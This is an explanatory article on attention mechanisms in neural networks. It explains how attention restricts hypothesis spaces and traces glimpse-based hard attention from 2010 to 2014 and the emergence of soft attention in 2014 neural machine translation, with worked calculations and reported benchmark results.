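# Attention mechanisms and the restriction of hypothesis spaces in deep learning

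## Hypothesis spaces and the problem of large inputs

In deep learning, attention is a mechanism that selects which parts of its input a neural network uses at each step of a computation. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and deep learning sets those weights from data in networks with many layers. Attention is the main component of the transformer, the type of network behind current language models, and is also used in systems that classify images, write captions or play games. There is no agreed explanation of why it works so well. Proposed explanations differ mostly over how attention affects the set of functions that a network can learn.

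### Learning from examples

Supervised learning starts with pairs of inputs and correct outputs, such as photographs and the names of the animals in them. A training procedure, usually gradient descent, adjusts the network's weights until its outputs match the correct ones. Gradient descent calculates whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the error, moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats. The goal is for the network to do well on inputs that were not among the examples.

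The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) compares a model's weights to knobs, with each setting giving a different program. The family of all these programs is the *hypothesis space*, the set of functions the model could end up computing after training.

Making the hypothesis space as large as possible can prevent a learner from generalizing. If images had only ten pixels, each black or white, there would be 1,024 possible images and 2^1024 ways of sorting them into cats and non-cats. After a learner had seen the correct labels for 1,000 of the images, 2^24 ways of sorting, nearly 17 million, would still agree with those labels. For each of the 24 remaining images, exactly half of these functions would label it a cat, so a learner that treated them all alike could only guess at random.

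To do better, the learner needs some reason to favor one function that fits the training data over another. In 1980, Tom Mitchell defined bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from agreement with the training examples. *Deep Learning in Astrophysics* (2025) repeats this definition. Such a bias is now called an *inductive bias*. It can be a hard restriction, as when a statistician considers only straight lines, or a preference that the data can override.

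A good bias lowers the *sample complexity*, the number of training examples needed to reach a given accuracy on new data. Battaglia, Hamrick and colleagues (2018) explain in *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks* that a bias usually makes the learner less flexible but reduces the number of examples it needs, and that a bias unsuited to the problem makes the results worse.

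*Towards a Theory of Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Chaudhry and Ren's notes on a lecture by Sham Kakade, gives a bound for the simplest case, a finite hypothesis space H. A number of examples proportional to log|H|/ε² is enough to find a function whose error is within ε of the best one in H. A larger H gives more chances for a bad function to look good on the training set by luck, but the probability of this for each function falls exponentially with the number of examples, so the number needed grows only logarithmically with |H|.

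If a computer stores each weight in 32 bits, N weights have 2^(32N) possible settings, and the logarithm of that number is proportional to N. The number of examples in the guarantee therefore grows linearly with the number of weights. That many examples are always enough, but real networks often need far fewer.

### The basic kinds of network

In a *fully connected* layer, each unit multiplies every input by a separate weight, adds up the products and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. Any input can affect any output, so Battaglia and colleagues rate the layer's inductive bias as very weak.

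A *convolutional* layer slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across an image and applies the same weights at every position. This design assumes that related pixels are close together, a property called locality, and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears.

A *recurrent* network reads a sequence one element at a time and keeps a hidden state, a list of numbers that serves as its memory. At each step it computes a new state from the old state and the current element. It uses the same weights at every step, so a fifty-word sentence needs no more weights than a five-word one.

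The *encoder-decoder* design joins two networks for tasks such as translation, where input and output may differ in length. The encoder turns the input into a vector (a list of numbers), and the decoder produces the output from that vector, one element at a time. In the simplest version, the vector has a fixed size and is the decoder's only source of information about the input.

In *reinforcement learning*, an agent acts in an environment, receives rewards, and has to find a policy that collects as much reward as possible, without correct outputs to copy. A policy is a rule that maps what the agent has observed to its next action. A supervised learner can score every function in its hypothesis space on one fixed set of examples, as Chaudhry and Ren point out, whereas an agent may see only the consequences of the actions it takes.

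### Counting weights

*Recurrent Models of Visual Attention* (Mnih, Heess and colleagues, 2014) reports tests on handwritten digits in grayscale images of 60 by 60 and 100 by 100 pixels. A fully connected layer of 256 units has one weight per pixel per unit, so it needs 921,600 weights for the smaller image and 2,560,000 for the larger. A convolutional layer with sixteen 10 by 10 filters needs 1,600 weights for either size.

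| Layer | 60 by 60 image | 100 by 100 image |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 256 units | 921,600 | 2,560,000 |
| Sixteen 10 by 10 filters | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| 256 units on top of the filters | 495,616 | 1,478,656 |

The last row shows that convolution stops the number of weights in its own layer from growing with the image, but the fully connected layer above it still grows. Each filter produces one number for each position at which it is applied, and a larger image has more positions. In the network that Mnih and colleagues trained, the filters move five pixels at a time and produce 1,936 numbers for the small image and 5,776 for the large one, all of which are inputs to the fully connected layer. Mnih and colleagues dealt with this by cutting that layer from 256 units to 86 for the larger images.

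Their results also suggest that a network's accuracy depends on how its weights are constrained, not only on their number. On 60 by 60 images with a digit at a random position, a fully connected network misclassified 7.56% of the test images, while a convolutional network with about as many weights misclassified 2.31%.

Dive into Deep Learning's *From Fully Connected Layers to Convolutions* illustrates this with a small example. A fully connected layer from eight input numbers to eight units has an 8 by 8 table of weights, 64 in all. If shifting the input by one place must shift the output by one place, the weight from input 3 to unit 2 must equal the weight from input 4 to unit 3, and so on down each diagonal of the table. There are 15 diagonals, so 15 free weights remain. If each unit also reads only its own position and the two neighbors, 3 weights remain, and the layer is convolutional.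 For a layer that maps a one-megapixel image to a grid of the same size, the same two constraints reduce the number of weights from a trillion to about four million, and then to 121 if each unit reads five pixels in every direction.

Each step removes functions from the hypothesis space. The final layer cannot treat the left edge of a picture differently from the right, and on its own it cannot distinguish an eye near the top of a passport photograph from a similar-looking nostril lower down. An architecture restricts a hypothesis space by fixing some weights at zero and tying others together before training starts, and training cannot recover the removed functions, however much data is used.

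### What "restriction" can mean

A writer who says that a design restricts a network may mean that the network can represent a smaller set of functions, that each step of the computation reads less of the input, or that training finds a good function more easily. These claims are easy to confuse because all three often hold at once in a convolutional layer, but some can hold without the others.

The first of the two steps, sharing weights without limiting distance, cuts the megapixel layer from a trillion weights to four million. This greatly shrinks the set of functions the layer can compute, but every unit still reads the whole image. In a *locally connected* layer, by contrast, units read small windows, as in a convolutional layer, but each window has its own weights, so the layer can compute many functions that a convolutional layer cannot. A recurrent network reads one word at a time,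 and its final state can depend on every word. Mnih and colleagues built a network that reads one small patch of an image per step, with a number of weights that need not grow with the image. This design fixes how much each step reads but leaves open how large the set of functions is, since the choice of patch can vary with what the network has seen.

Locality and weight sharing also separately reduce the number of examples a network needs. *Role of Locality and Weight Sharing in Image-Based Tasks* (Lahoti, Karp and colleagues, 2024) analyzes an artificial image made of k patches with d numbers each. One random patch contains a faint pattern or its negative, the rest contain noise, and the network has to tell whether the image contains the pattern or the negative. Ignoring the noise level and logarithmic factors, a fully connected network needs at least on the order of k²d examples, a locally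 connected one at least kd, and a convolutional one at most k + d. The fully connected network needs one factor of k to discover where the patches are, which locality makes unnecessary, and another to learn the pattern afresh in each patch, which weight sharing makes unnecessary.

Those savings depend on the data. Mori and Weber (2026), in *The role of locality and weight sharing in convolutional neural networks*, compared convolutional and locally connected networks whose units read identical windows at P positions. When the contents of the positions are unrelated, the convolutional network learns exactly P times faster, and so from P times fewer examples. But nearby regions of natural images resemble each other. When the positions were correlated and the learning rate (the size of each weight adjustment) was tuned to the length of training, the locally connected network was ahead early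 and the convolutional one later. In earlier experiments that Mori and Weber cite, d'Ascoli and colleagues (2019) found that the convolutional constraint helped mainly in the early stages. Mori and Weber studied a small two-layer network learning to copy another on random inputs, so their results don't establish what happens with photographs.

A hypothesis space can contain the right function even when training is unlikely to find it. *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?* (Li, Zhang and Arora, 2020) gives a clear example. A wide enough fully connected network can reproduce any convolutional one, since training would only have to set the unneeded weights to zero and make the others equal. But according to *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021), training is very unlikely to find the convolutional solution unless the designer enforces these constraints.

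Li and colleagues proved that convolutional networks need fewer examples than fully connected ones on a simple task. The input is d random numbers, and the label records whether the squares of the first half add up to more than the squares of the second half. A convolutional network can learn this from a number of examples that does not grow with d, while a fully connected one needs a number that grows at least as fast as d². The proof relies on the fact that a fully connected network that starts from random Gaussian weights and trains by ordinary gradient descent makes the same predictions if the coordinates of all training and test inputs are rotated together. It therefore cannot favor the original coordinates, in which the task is easy, over rotated ones. The gap depends on both the training procedure and the architecture.

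If training matters this much, perhaps the hypothesis space need not be small at all. That is the position of Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, who calls hard restrictions unnecessary and arguably undesirable. He fitted curves to data with a 2nd-order polynomial, a 15th-order polynomial, and a 15th-order polynomial with a penalty that grows with the order of each term. The penalized version did as well as or better than the other two at every data size, because it used the higher terms only when the data called for them. The theory behind this replaces the count of functions with a weighting. Before seeing any data, give each function h a share P(h), with the shares adding up to one. Then with probability at least 1 − δ, after n examples,

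true error of h ≤ training error of h + √[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n].

If all functions get equal shares, ln(1/P(h)) equals ln|H|, which depends only on the size of the space. If simple functions get large shares, the term is small for a learner that settles on one of them, even if the space also contains billions of complicated functions. So the number of weights indicates the size of the hypothesis space but not how hard it is to learn in. Built-in structure is still useful under Wilson's argument, since his polynomial needed a well-chosen penalty, and Li and colleagues' fully connected network shows what happens when the preference built into training does not suit the task.

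*Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* (2020) calls inductive biases "training data in disguise" and warns that their advantage may be smaller on very large datasets. If attention helps by restricting the hypothesis space, its benefit should be largest when examples are scarce.

### The account and its rivals

Whether self-attention narrows the hypothesis space depends on what it is compared with. Transformers impose fewer restrictions than convolutional networks, according to *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023). Their self-attention layers, in which the elements of a sequence attend to each other, drop the built-in assumptions of convolutional and recurrent layers. There are still formal results, such as those in *Inductive Biases and Variable Creation in Self-Attention Mechanisms* (2021), on how few examples self-attention needs to learn certain functions.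 Self-attention is more restricted than a fully connected layer over the same text, because the fully connected layer needs new weights for every additional word and self-attention does not.

The explanation tested here is that attention succeeds because selecting parts of the input shrinks the hypothesis space a network must search, which makes it feasible to learn from large images and long texts. One rival explanation is that attention expanded what networks could represent by letting them use connections across the input that earlier designs could not express. The other is that attention mainly made training faster and changed little about what the trained network could compute.

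*Structured Attention Networks* (2017) describes attention as "crucially important for scaling systems for many tasks", but this success at scale does not distinguish between the three explanations, because all of them predict it. A case in which a network without attention catches up once its training improves would be more telling. A footnote to the essay *Expressivity, Trainability, and Generalization in Machine Learning* (2017) raises this possibility for encoder-decoder networks, with the guess that proper initialization, a better choice of starting weights, might be enough for them to catch up.

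## 2010 to 2014: Networks that look at one part of an image at a time

The human eye sees fine detail only in a small area at the center of its gaze, the fovea, and takes in a scene by moving from point to point. Around 2010, researchers began to build deep networks that read images in a similar way, one small patch, or *glimpse*, at a time. The network chooses where to take the next glimpse. This is a form of *hard attention*, which picks one or a few parts of the input and ignores the rest.

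### Precursors

In *Learning to combine foveal glimpses with a third-order Boltzmann machine*, Larochelle and Hinton (2010) built what they believed was the first system that jointly learned to recognize objects from glimpses and to choose the glimpses. Its artificial retina copied the pixels near a chosen point and averaged the rest over regions that grew with distance from that point. On digit images of 28 by 28 pixels, each glimpse reduced 784 pixel values to 98, made up of 38 sharp pixels and 60 blurred regions.

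A stroke on the left of a digit means something different from the same stroke on the right, so the recognizer must take into account where each glimpse came from. Larochelle and Hinton gave each location its own learned list of numbers, which multiply the features extracted from the glimpse. All locations share the same feature detectors, so a new location requires only one more list. A second component, the controller, scores each location. Training pushes the score toward the log-probability that the recognizer assigns to the correct label after a glimpse there.

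The system sorted 100 by 100 pixel photographs of faces into seven expressions and was right 62.7% of the time after six glimpses. A support vector machine, a standard classifier of the period, reached 58.2% on the whole images. But each glimpse covered about 2,000 pixels, so six glimpses totaled about 12,000, more than the 10,000 in the image.

A smaller experiment is more informative about learning where to look. The system had to classify a short bar near the edge of a 15 by 15 image as horizontal or vertical. A symbol at the center indicated the bar's location but not its direction. The system trained on all 48 possible images. It made no errors when the training objective also included modeling the images, but did no better than chance when trained on the labels alone, even for twice as long. Because the symbol was unrelated to the label, the recognizer never learned features for it,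 so the controller could not use it to decide where to look. Training on the labels alone failed even though the hypothesis space contained the right function and no example was missing.

Denil, Bazzani and colleagues (2011), in *Learning where to Attend with Deep Architectures for Image Tracking*, applied glimpses to video, partly because deep models of the time needed too many parameters to handle large images. Their system follows a moving object by comparing one part of it at a time with a stored template, and its reward is its certainty about the object's position. In ten videos of a handwritten digit moving among other digits, the average tracking error was 2.5 pixels when the system learned which of nine points to look at, 85.9 pixels when it chose at random, and 122.5 pixels when it followed a fixed order.

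The learning method that gave the 2.5-pixel result requires the reward that each of the nine points would have given at every step, which is unrealistic when the system can look at only one. A direct adaptation that used only the chosen point's reward did poorly. Denil and colleagues got good results again by assuming that neighboring points have similar rewards. This assumption also let the system choose any location instead of one of nine.

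### The Recurrent Attention Model

Both of these systems chose each glimpse for its immediate benefit. In June 2014, Mnih and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced the Recurrent Attention Model, which is trained on the final result of a whole sequence of glimpses. It uses *recurrent attention*, in which the hidden state of a recurrent network determines where the network looks next. Each step has four parts.

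1. The *glimpse sensor* cuts several square patches out of the image, all centered on the current location and each twice as wide as the one before. It shrinks them all to the size of the smallest. A small network then combines the patches with the coordinates of the location into a vector g of 256 numbers.
2. The *recurrent core* updates the hidden state, also 256 numbers, by the rule hₜ = Rect(A hₜ₋₁ + B gₜ). A and B are tables of weights, and Rect replaces negative values with zero.
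3. The *location network* turns the hidden state into a pair of coordinates. The next location is a random draw from a bell curve around that point.
4. The *action network* turns the hidden state into an output. For a classifier this is a probability for each label, which counts only after the last glimpse. In a game it is a move.

For images of 100 by 100 pixels, the sensor takes four patches, 12, 24, 48 and 96 pixels wide, and shrinks each to 12 by 12. A glimpse has 4 × 144 = 576 numbers, so eight glimpses have 4,608, a little under half of the image's 10,000 pixels. The reduction nearly disappears for images of 60 by 60 pixels, where the sensor takes three patches and eight glimpses have 3,456 numbers for 3,600 pixels. The widest patch covers most of the image, so the network always receives a blurred view of the surroundings and loses only the fine detail away from the chosen point.

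Based on the layer sizes that Mnih and colleagues report, their model has about 274,000 weights with four patches, regardless of image size. They gave the convolutional network they compared it with roughly the same number. Their text lists sixteen filters for that network, which is the number used for the weight counts in the previous section, but their captions list eight, and only eight would make the two networks similar in size.

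### Learning where to look

Backpropagation, the usual way to compute the adjustments for gradient descent, needs an unbroken chain of smooth operations from each weight to the error. Choosing a location breaks this chain because the model draws the location at random and the sensor then copies the pixels there. Wood, Cole and Booth (2019) explain in *NEURO-DRAM*, a later glimpse model for brain scans, that the sampling step introduces discontinuities that rule out ordinary backpropagation. The training data also don't show the model where to look, since they contain only the correct digit for each image.

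Mnih and colleagues therefore treated the choice of location as a reinforcement learning problem. The model receives a reward R of 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. A method called REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, estimates how the expected reward J changes with the weights θ from M trial runs:

∇J ≈ (1/M) Σᵢ Σₜ ∇ log π(lₜⁱ | sₜⁱ; θ) (Rⁱ − bₜⁱ)

Here π is the probability density that the policy assigned to the location l chosen at step t of run i, given s, everything the model had processed by then. The *baseline* b is the model's estimate of the reward at that point. The update makes a run's locations more likely if the reward is above the baseline and less likely if the reward is below it. For example, if the baseline is 0.9, a correct answer counts as +0.1 and a wrong one as −0.9. With a bell-curve policy, the update moves the center of the curve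 toward the sampled point or away from it.

Without a baseline, every correct answer would reinforce all the locations that preceded it, useful or not, and wrong answers would have no effect. Subtracting the baseline b can greatly reduce the random variation in the estimate, and it leaves the average unchanged as long as b does not depend on the location chosen. The variation remains a problem because all the glimpses share a single reward at the end. A good last glimpse can reinforce seven poor ones before it, and it takes many trials to tell them apart.

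Mnih and colleagues used rewards to train only the location network. They trained the action network, which classifies the image, on the labels. A label gives the correct answer, whereas a reward of 0 shows only that the network's answer was wrong. They passed the gradients from the labels back through the recurrent core and the glimpse network to train those parts as well.

### Digits and clutter

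On ordinary 28 by 28 digits, a model with one random 8 by 8 glimpse misclassified 42.85% of the test images. With six glimpses the error fell to 1.29%, about the same as the 1.35% of a fully connected network that took the whole image as input.

In the harder tests, Mnih and colleagues placed a digit at a random position in a larger image and scattered fragments of other digits around it, four on 60 by 60 images and eight on 100 by 100 images. Their paper exists in two versions with different results. *DRAW*, a 2015 paper on image generation by Gregor, Danihelka and colleagues, quotes 14.35% and 8.11% for the larger task. These figures come from the version published at the NIPS conference later in 2014.

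| Image size and network | Error, June 2014 preprint | Error, published version |
|---|---|---|
| 60 by 60, convolutional | 7.83% | 8.09% |
| 60 by 60, eight learned glimpses | 5.23% | 4.04% |
| 60 by 60, eight random glimpses | not reported | 14.4% |
| 100 by 100, convolutional | 16.51% | 14.35% |
| 100 by 100, eight learned glimpses | 10.83% | 8.11% |
| 100 by 100, eight random glimpses | not reported | 28.4% |

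The glimpse model performs best in both versions, but every error rate changed between them, so Mnih and colleagues evidently trained the networks again. The published version mentions batches of 20 images and a learning rate that falls steadily to zero, neither of which appears in the preprint. These may explain most of the improvement, but Mnih and colleagues do not discuss it.

Mnih and colleagues claim that glimpses save computation, since the work per glimpse does not have to grow with the image. They also claim that glimpses make the task easier, because the network can center them on the object and exclude the surrounding clutter. The second claim is close to the idea that attention shrinks the hypothesis space, since a recognizer that always receives a centered digit has fewer variations to learn.

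The results give the second claim some support. In the published version, learned glimpses cut the convolutional network's error by about a quarter on uncluttered 60 by 60 images and by half on cluttered ones. But random glimpses did much worse than the convolutional network, so reading less of the image helps only with a good policy for choosing where to look, which the model also has to learn.

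These tests cannot show whether glimpses reduce sample complexity, because training examples were plentiful. Mnih and colleagues generated the images during training. A 28 by 28 digit fits into a 60 by 60 image in 1,089 positions, so the 50,000 original digits yield about 54 million different images even without clutter.

Learning the policy was also hard. Mnih and colleagues report in a footnote that when they had the model choose from a fixed list of locations, they had difficulty training it with more than 25. Eight choices from 25 locations allow about 150 billion sequences. Continuous coordinates probably worked better because nearby locations tend to give similar rewards, so what the model learns from trying one location also applies to its neighbors. Denil and colleagues relied on the same property.

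The same design can also play a game. In Catch, a one-pixel ball falls down a screen of 24 by 24 pixels, bouncing off the sides, and the player moves a two-pixel paddle to meet it. The agent saw three 6 by 6 patches at a time and received a reward only for a catch. After 20 million frames, the best agent caught the ball about 85% of the time. It had learned to track the ball near the bottom of the screen without being rewarded for looking at it. Mnih and colleagues did not report results for an agent that saw the full screen, so the experiment does not show whether glimpses made the game easier to learn.

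### House numbers

Ba, Mnih and Kavukcuoglu (2014), in *Multiple Object Recognition with Visual Attention*, moved from artificial images to photographs of house numbers from Google Street View. Their network begins with a low-resolution view of the whole image, which helps it choose where to look first. The upper of its two recurrent layers picks locations, and only that layer receives the low-resolution view. The classifier uses the lower layer, which keeps the network from classifying from the blurred overview.

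They also showed that the mixture of labels and rewards follows from a single objective. Let I be the image, y the correct label and l a sequence of locations. The log-probability of the correct label has a lower bound:

log Σₗ p(l | I) p(y | l, I) ≥ Σₗ p(l | I) log p(y | l, I)

The gradient of the right-hand side has two terms. One trains the classifier on the sampled glimpses, and the other makes a sequence of locations more or less likely according to log p(y | l, I). When the glimpses miss the object, this logarithm can become very negative and cause very large updates. Ba and colleagues replaced it with a reward of 0 or 1, minus a baseline, which gives REINFORCE.

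On tightly cropped images of 54 by 54 pixels, a single glimpse network misread 5.1% of the house numbers, compared with 4.11% for a ten-layer convolutional network. Ba and colleagues reduced the error to 3.9% by combining two glimpse networks, one reading from left to right and one from right to left, and averaging over several runs. This was about the same as the best earlier result of 3.96%. When they enlarged the images to 110 by 110 pixels to include more of the surroundings, the retrained convolutional network misread 5.60% and the fine-tuned pair of glimpse networks misread 4.46%.

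The reductions in size and computation were larger than the gains in accuracy. With the larger images, the convolutional network grew from 51 million weights to 169 million, while a glimpse network stayed at 14 million. One run of the glimpse network took at most 0.2 billion arithmetic operations at either image size, while the convolutional network took 2.1 billion on the smaller images and 8.5 billion on the larger ones. The averaged pair, the most accurate version, took 2.2 billion on the larger images.

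Ba and colleagues also found that the glimpse network overfitted less, meaning it was less prone to learning accidental details of the training images. A smaller hypothesis space would be expected to have this effect, but they thought the likely cause was the randomness of the glimpses during training, which shows the network different versions of the same image. Their experiments do not distinguish between the two explanations.

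### Natural images and the return of glimpses

Photographs of varied objects were harder. *Saccader* (Elsayed, Kornblith and Le, 2019) reports that an earlier attempt to apply Ba and colleagues' model to photographs of dog breeds gave only a modest improvement over a network without attention, and that glimpses after the first helped little. When a network is rewarded only for a correct final answer, it learns very little while nearly all its answers are wrong.

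Elsayed and colleagues got around this by training the network in two stages before starting trial and error with REINFORCE. They first trained it to classify images from all their patches, then trained the location component to rank patches by how strongly each one indicated some category. On ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 categories, their best models put the correct category first for 75% of test images while using less than a third of the image area. Ordinary convolutional networks were slightly more accurate. The policy chose among 361 locations, many more than the 25 that had caused difficulty for Mnih and colleagues. The network still processed the whole image, because it computed features for all 361 locations before choosing among them, so hard attention restricted only what the final prediction depended on.

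In the clearest case with few training examples, Wood and colleagues trained their model to recognize Alzheimer's disease from 797 three-dimensional brain scans of 216 people. It significantly outperformed a convolutional network of the same design as its own glimpse network, and it did just as well on scans from another dataset. They attribute the better generalization to the model's fewer weights and lower computation. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of glimpses, because clinical data, including memory test scores, could also guide where the model looked.

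Recent work uses glimpses with much larger networks. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Emulating Human-like Adaptive Vision for Efficient and Flexible Machine Visual Perception*, describe the early work as using small models and tiny experiments. Their system, AdaptiveNN, first processes a shrunken version of the image, then examines selected patches with a large convolutional network or transformer. A second output estimates how much another glimpse would help, and the system stops when the estimate falls below a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces the computation without retraining.

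To train AdaptiveNN, Wang and colleagues split the gradient into a supervised term and a reinforcement term, much as Ba and colleagues had done. Their reward is the negative of the model's classification loss, which is the logarithm that Ba and colleagues had discarded as too noisy. They reduce the noise by rewarding each glimpse for the improvement it brings and by subtracting a learned baseline. On seven image-recognition benchmarks, AdaptiveNN used a quarter to an eighth of the computation of networks that process the whole image and matched their accuracy. On road signs in photographs taken from moving cars, it reached equal accuracy with 28 times less computation. These savings support the first of Mnih and colleagues' claims, but they leave open whether glimpses reduce the number of examples a network needs.

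Other recent work keeps the same basic approach. *Vision encoders should be image size agnostic and task driven* (2025) also uses reinforcement learning to train a policy that chooses the next glimpse, but without the recurrent network of the 2014 models. *Debiasing Central Fixation Confounds Reveals a Peripheral "Sweet Spot" for Human-like Scanpaths* (2026) uses REINFORCE to train a glimpse network's choice of locations, and compares the network's gaze path with that of human viewers. *EVA* (2026), another hard-attention classifier, identifies the high variance of REINFORCE as a problem with the original model.

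## 2014: Soft attention in machine translation

*Soft attention* appeared in research on machine translation in September 2014, three months after the Recurrent Attention Model. A network with soft attention takes a weighted average over all parts of the input, rather than picking one place to look as a glimpse network does. It makes no random choices, so ordinary backpropagation can train the whole network.

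### One vector for a whole sentence

The leading translation systems of the time were phrase-based, meaning they assembled a translation from short phrases using statistics from large collections of translated text. Neural networks mostly served as an extra component. In *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder-Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation*, for example, Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2014) trained an encoder-decoder network to score phrase pairs for such a system.

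Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014), in *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, used the same design to translate whole sentences. The encoder and decoder were both LSTMs, recurrent networks with gates that control what the memory keeps and discards. Each had four layers of 1,000 units with two numbers per unit, so the encoder passed 8,000 numbers to the decoder for every sentence, regardless of its length.

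Researchers usually score translations with BLEU, which measures how many of the output's sequences of one to four words also occur in a human translation and penalizes output that is too short. Scores run from 0 to 100, but even a good translation scores far below 100 because two translators seldom choose the same words. Scores are comparable only on the same test set. On a standard English-French test, five of Sutskever and colleagues' networks together scored 34.81, one network alone scored 30.59, and a phrase-based system scored 33.30.

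Smaller networks did worse, especially on long sentences. Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2014), in *On the Properties of Neural Machine Translation*, trained an encoder-decoder with a 1,000-number vector on sentences of up to 30 words. It scored 20.99 on test sentences of 10 to 20 words but only 13.92 on the full test set. The phrase-based system Moses showed no such drop, scoring 32.00 and 33.30. The network translated one 44-word sentence about keeping cannabis businesses away from schools as a short sentence about children's rights and a blood-collection company.

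Cho and colleagues thought the most obvious explanation for the decline was that a fixed-length vector could not hold a long, complicated sentence. They also suspected the decoder, because the performance of a second network with a very different encoder declined in the same way. *Overcoming the Curse of Sentence Length for Neural Machine Translation* (2014) describes a workaround that cuts long sentences into clauses and translates each one separately.

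The explanation based on capacity is incomplete. Sutskever and colleagues found no decline on sentences of up to 35 words and only a slight one on the longest. They attributed this to giving the encoder the English words in reverse order, which raised the score of a single network from 26.17 to 30.59. If a ten-word sentence has a ten-word translation in the same word order, an encoder that reads forward leaves every word ten steps away from its translation. If it reads backward, the first word is one step away, the second three steps, and the tenth nineteen. The average is still ten, but the short distances make it easier for gradient descent to begin linking the two sentences. Reversing the words did not enlarge the vector, so at least part of the difficulty lay in training.

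A rough calculation also suggests that the vector had enough room. A sequence of 50 words from a vocabulary of 30,000 takes about 750 bits to store, while 1,000 numbers of 32 bits each take 32,000. A network cannot use every bit reliably, but *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (2025) showed that the language model Llama-3.1-8B could reproduce texts of up to 1,568 tokens from a single input vector, or 792 tokens when the words were random. The researchers optimized a separate vector for each text, which is much easier than training an encoder to produce a good vector for any sentence.

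The follow-up experiments in *Progressive Cramming* (2026) found that the limit rises with the depth and width of the network that reads the vector. This supports Cho and colleagues' suspicion about the decoder. A fixed-length vector was a bottleneck for the networks of 2014 mainly because they could not learn to use it well.

### How soft attention works

Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, removed the need for a single vector. Their encoder keeps one vector for each source word, and the decoder computes a new combination of these vectors for every word it produces. According to Turing Post, an online publication about AI, Bengio came up with the term "attention".

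The encoder consists of two recurrent networks of 1,000 units each, one reading the sentence from left to right and the other from right to left. Joining their states at word j gives a vector hⱼ of 2,000 numbers, which Bahdanau and colleagues call an *annotation*. Recurrent networks represent recent inputs best, so hⱼ mainly describes word j and its neighbors, with some information about the rest of the sentence.

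Before it produces output word i, the decoder has a state sᵢ₋₁ of 1,000 numbers, which depends on the translation so far. A small network compares this state with each annotation and gives each source word a score:

eᵢⱼ = vᵀ tanh(W sᵢ₋₁ + U hⱼ)

Here W and U are tables of weights, v is a list of weights, and tanh squeezes each number into the range from −1 to 1. A function called *softmax* turns the scores into attention weights, which are positive and add up to one:

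αᵢⱼ = exp(eᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(eᵢₖ)

The weighted average of the annotations is the *context vector* for this step:

cᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ hⱼ

The decoder computes its new state from the old state, the previous output word and cᵢ, and then predicts the next word.

For example, suppose the source phrase is "European Economic Area" and its three words have scores of 0, 1 and 3. The exponentials are 1, 2.72 and 20.09, which add up to 23.80. Dividing by this sum gives weights of 0.04, 0.11 and 0.84, so the context vector consists mostly of the annotation of "Area". The ratio between two weights depends only on the difference between their scores. A word that scores 2 higher than another gets about 7 times the weight, and one that scores 10 higher gets about 22,000 times, so the average can come very close to selecting a single word.

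The scores in this example are invented, but the phrase comes from one of Bahdanau and colleagues' test sentences. Their network correctly began the French phrase with "zone", giving most weight to "Area", and then attended to the other two words in reverse order. An average can be better than a single choice because a translation may depend on more than one word. To translate "the man" as "l'homme", the network must choose among "le", "la", "les" and "l'", which requires information from both "the" and "man".

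The training data contain pairs of sentences but do not show which words correspond. The network learns this because every step from the scores to the predicted word is smooth, so backpropagation can calculate how a small change in any score would affect the error. In the example above, raising the score of "Area" slightly increases its weight at a rate of 0.84 × (1 − 0.84), or about 0.13 per unit, and reduces the other two weights by the same total. Each training sentence therefore gives information about all the source words at once, whereas the reward in the Recurrent Attention Model gave information only about the places the network had visited. However, soft attention saves no computation, since the network must process every word.

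### The English-French results

Bahdanau and colleagues compared their network with a plain encoder-decoder trained on the same 348 million words. They trained each network twice, once on sentences of up to 30 words and once on sentences of up to 50. All the networks used a vocabulary of 30,000 words per language and replaced any other word with an unknown-word marker. This lowers BLEU, so the last column of the table gives the scores on sentences without unknown words.

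| System | All test sentences | No unknown words |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, up to 30 words | 13.93 | 24.19 |
| Attention, up to 30 words | 21.50 | 31.44 |
| Plain, up to 50 words | 17.82 | 26.71 |
| Attention, up to 50 words | 26.75 | 34.16 |
| Attention, up to 50 words, longer training | 28.45 | 36.15 |
| Moses (phrase-based) | 33.30 | 35.63 |

Attention added 7.6 BLEU points with the shorter training sentences and 8.9 with the longer ones. The attention network trained on short sentences also beat the plain network trained on longer ones, 21.50 to 17.82. On sentences without unknown words, an attention network trained for more time scored slightly higher than Moses, which also used 418 million words of monolingual text.

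The plain network's scores fell sharply on long sentences, but the attention network trained on sentences of up to 50 words showed no drop even at 50 words or more. One test sentence defined a doctor's right to admit patients "based on his status as a health care worker". The plain network ended its translation with the French for "based on his state of health", while the attention network translated the phrase correctly.

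Bahdanau and colleagues also report the average error per sentence during training, measured as the negative log-probability of the correct translation. The networks trained for about the same number of hours, but the attention network was slower per step, so on sentences of up to 50 words it went through the data 2.2 times, compared with 4.5 for the plain network. The attention network still had a lower error on both the training sentences (40.7 against 44.0) and separate development sentences (38.1 against 43.6).

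Attention reduced the training error, which reducing overfitting alone would not have done. This suggests that attention made better functions available or easier to find. In networks trained on sentences of up to 30 words, it reduced the error by 5% on the training sentences and by 11% on the development sentences, which included longer ones. It therefore also helped these networks generalize to longer sentences than they were trained on, as a suitable inductive bias would.

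### Was it the attention?

The comparison is flawed because the encoder also changed, from reading only left to right to reading in both directions. Britz, Goldie and colleagues (2017), in *Massive Exploration of Neural Machine Translation Architectures*, later separated the two changes in English-German translation. With attention, a two-directional encoder scored 21.78 and a single-layer encoder reading in one direction scored 20.54. Without attention, the two-directional encoder scored 9.98, or 11.57 when the decoder received the encoder's final state at every step. Most of the gain therefore came from attention, at least in networks of this size.

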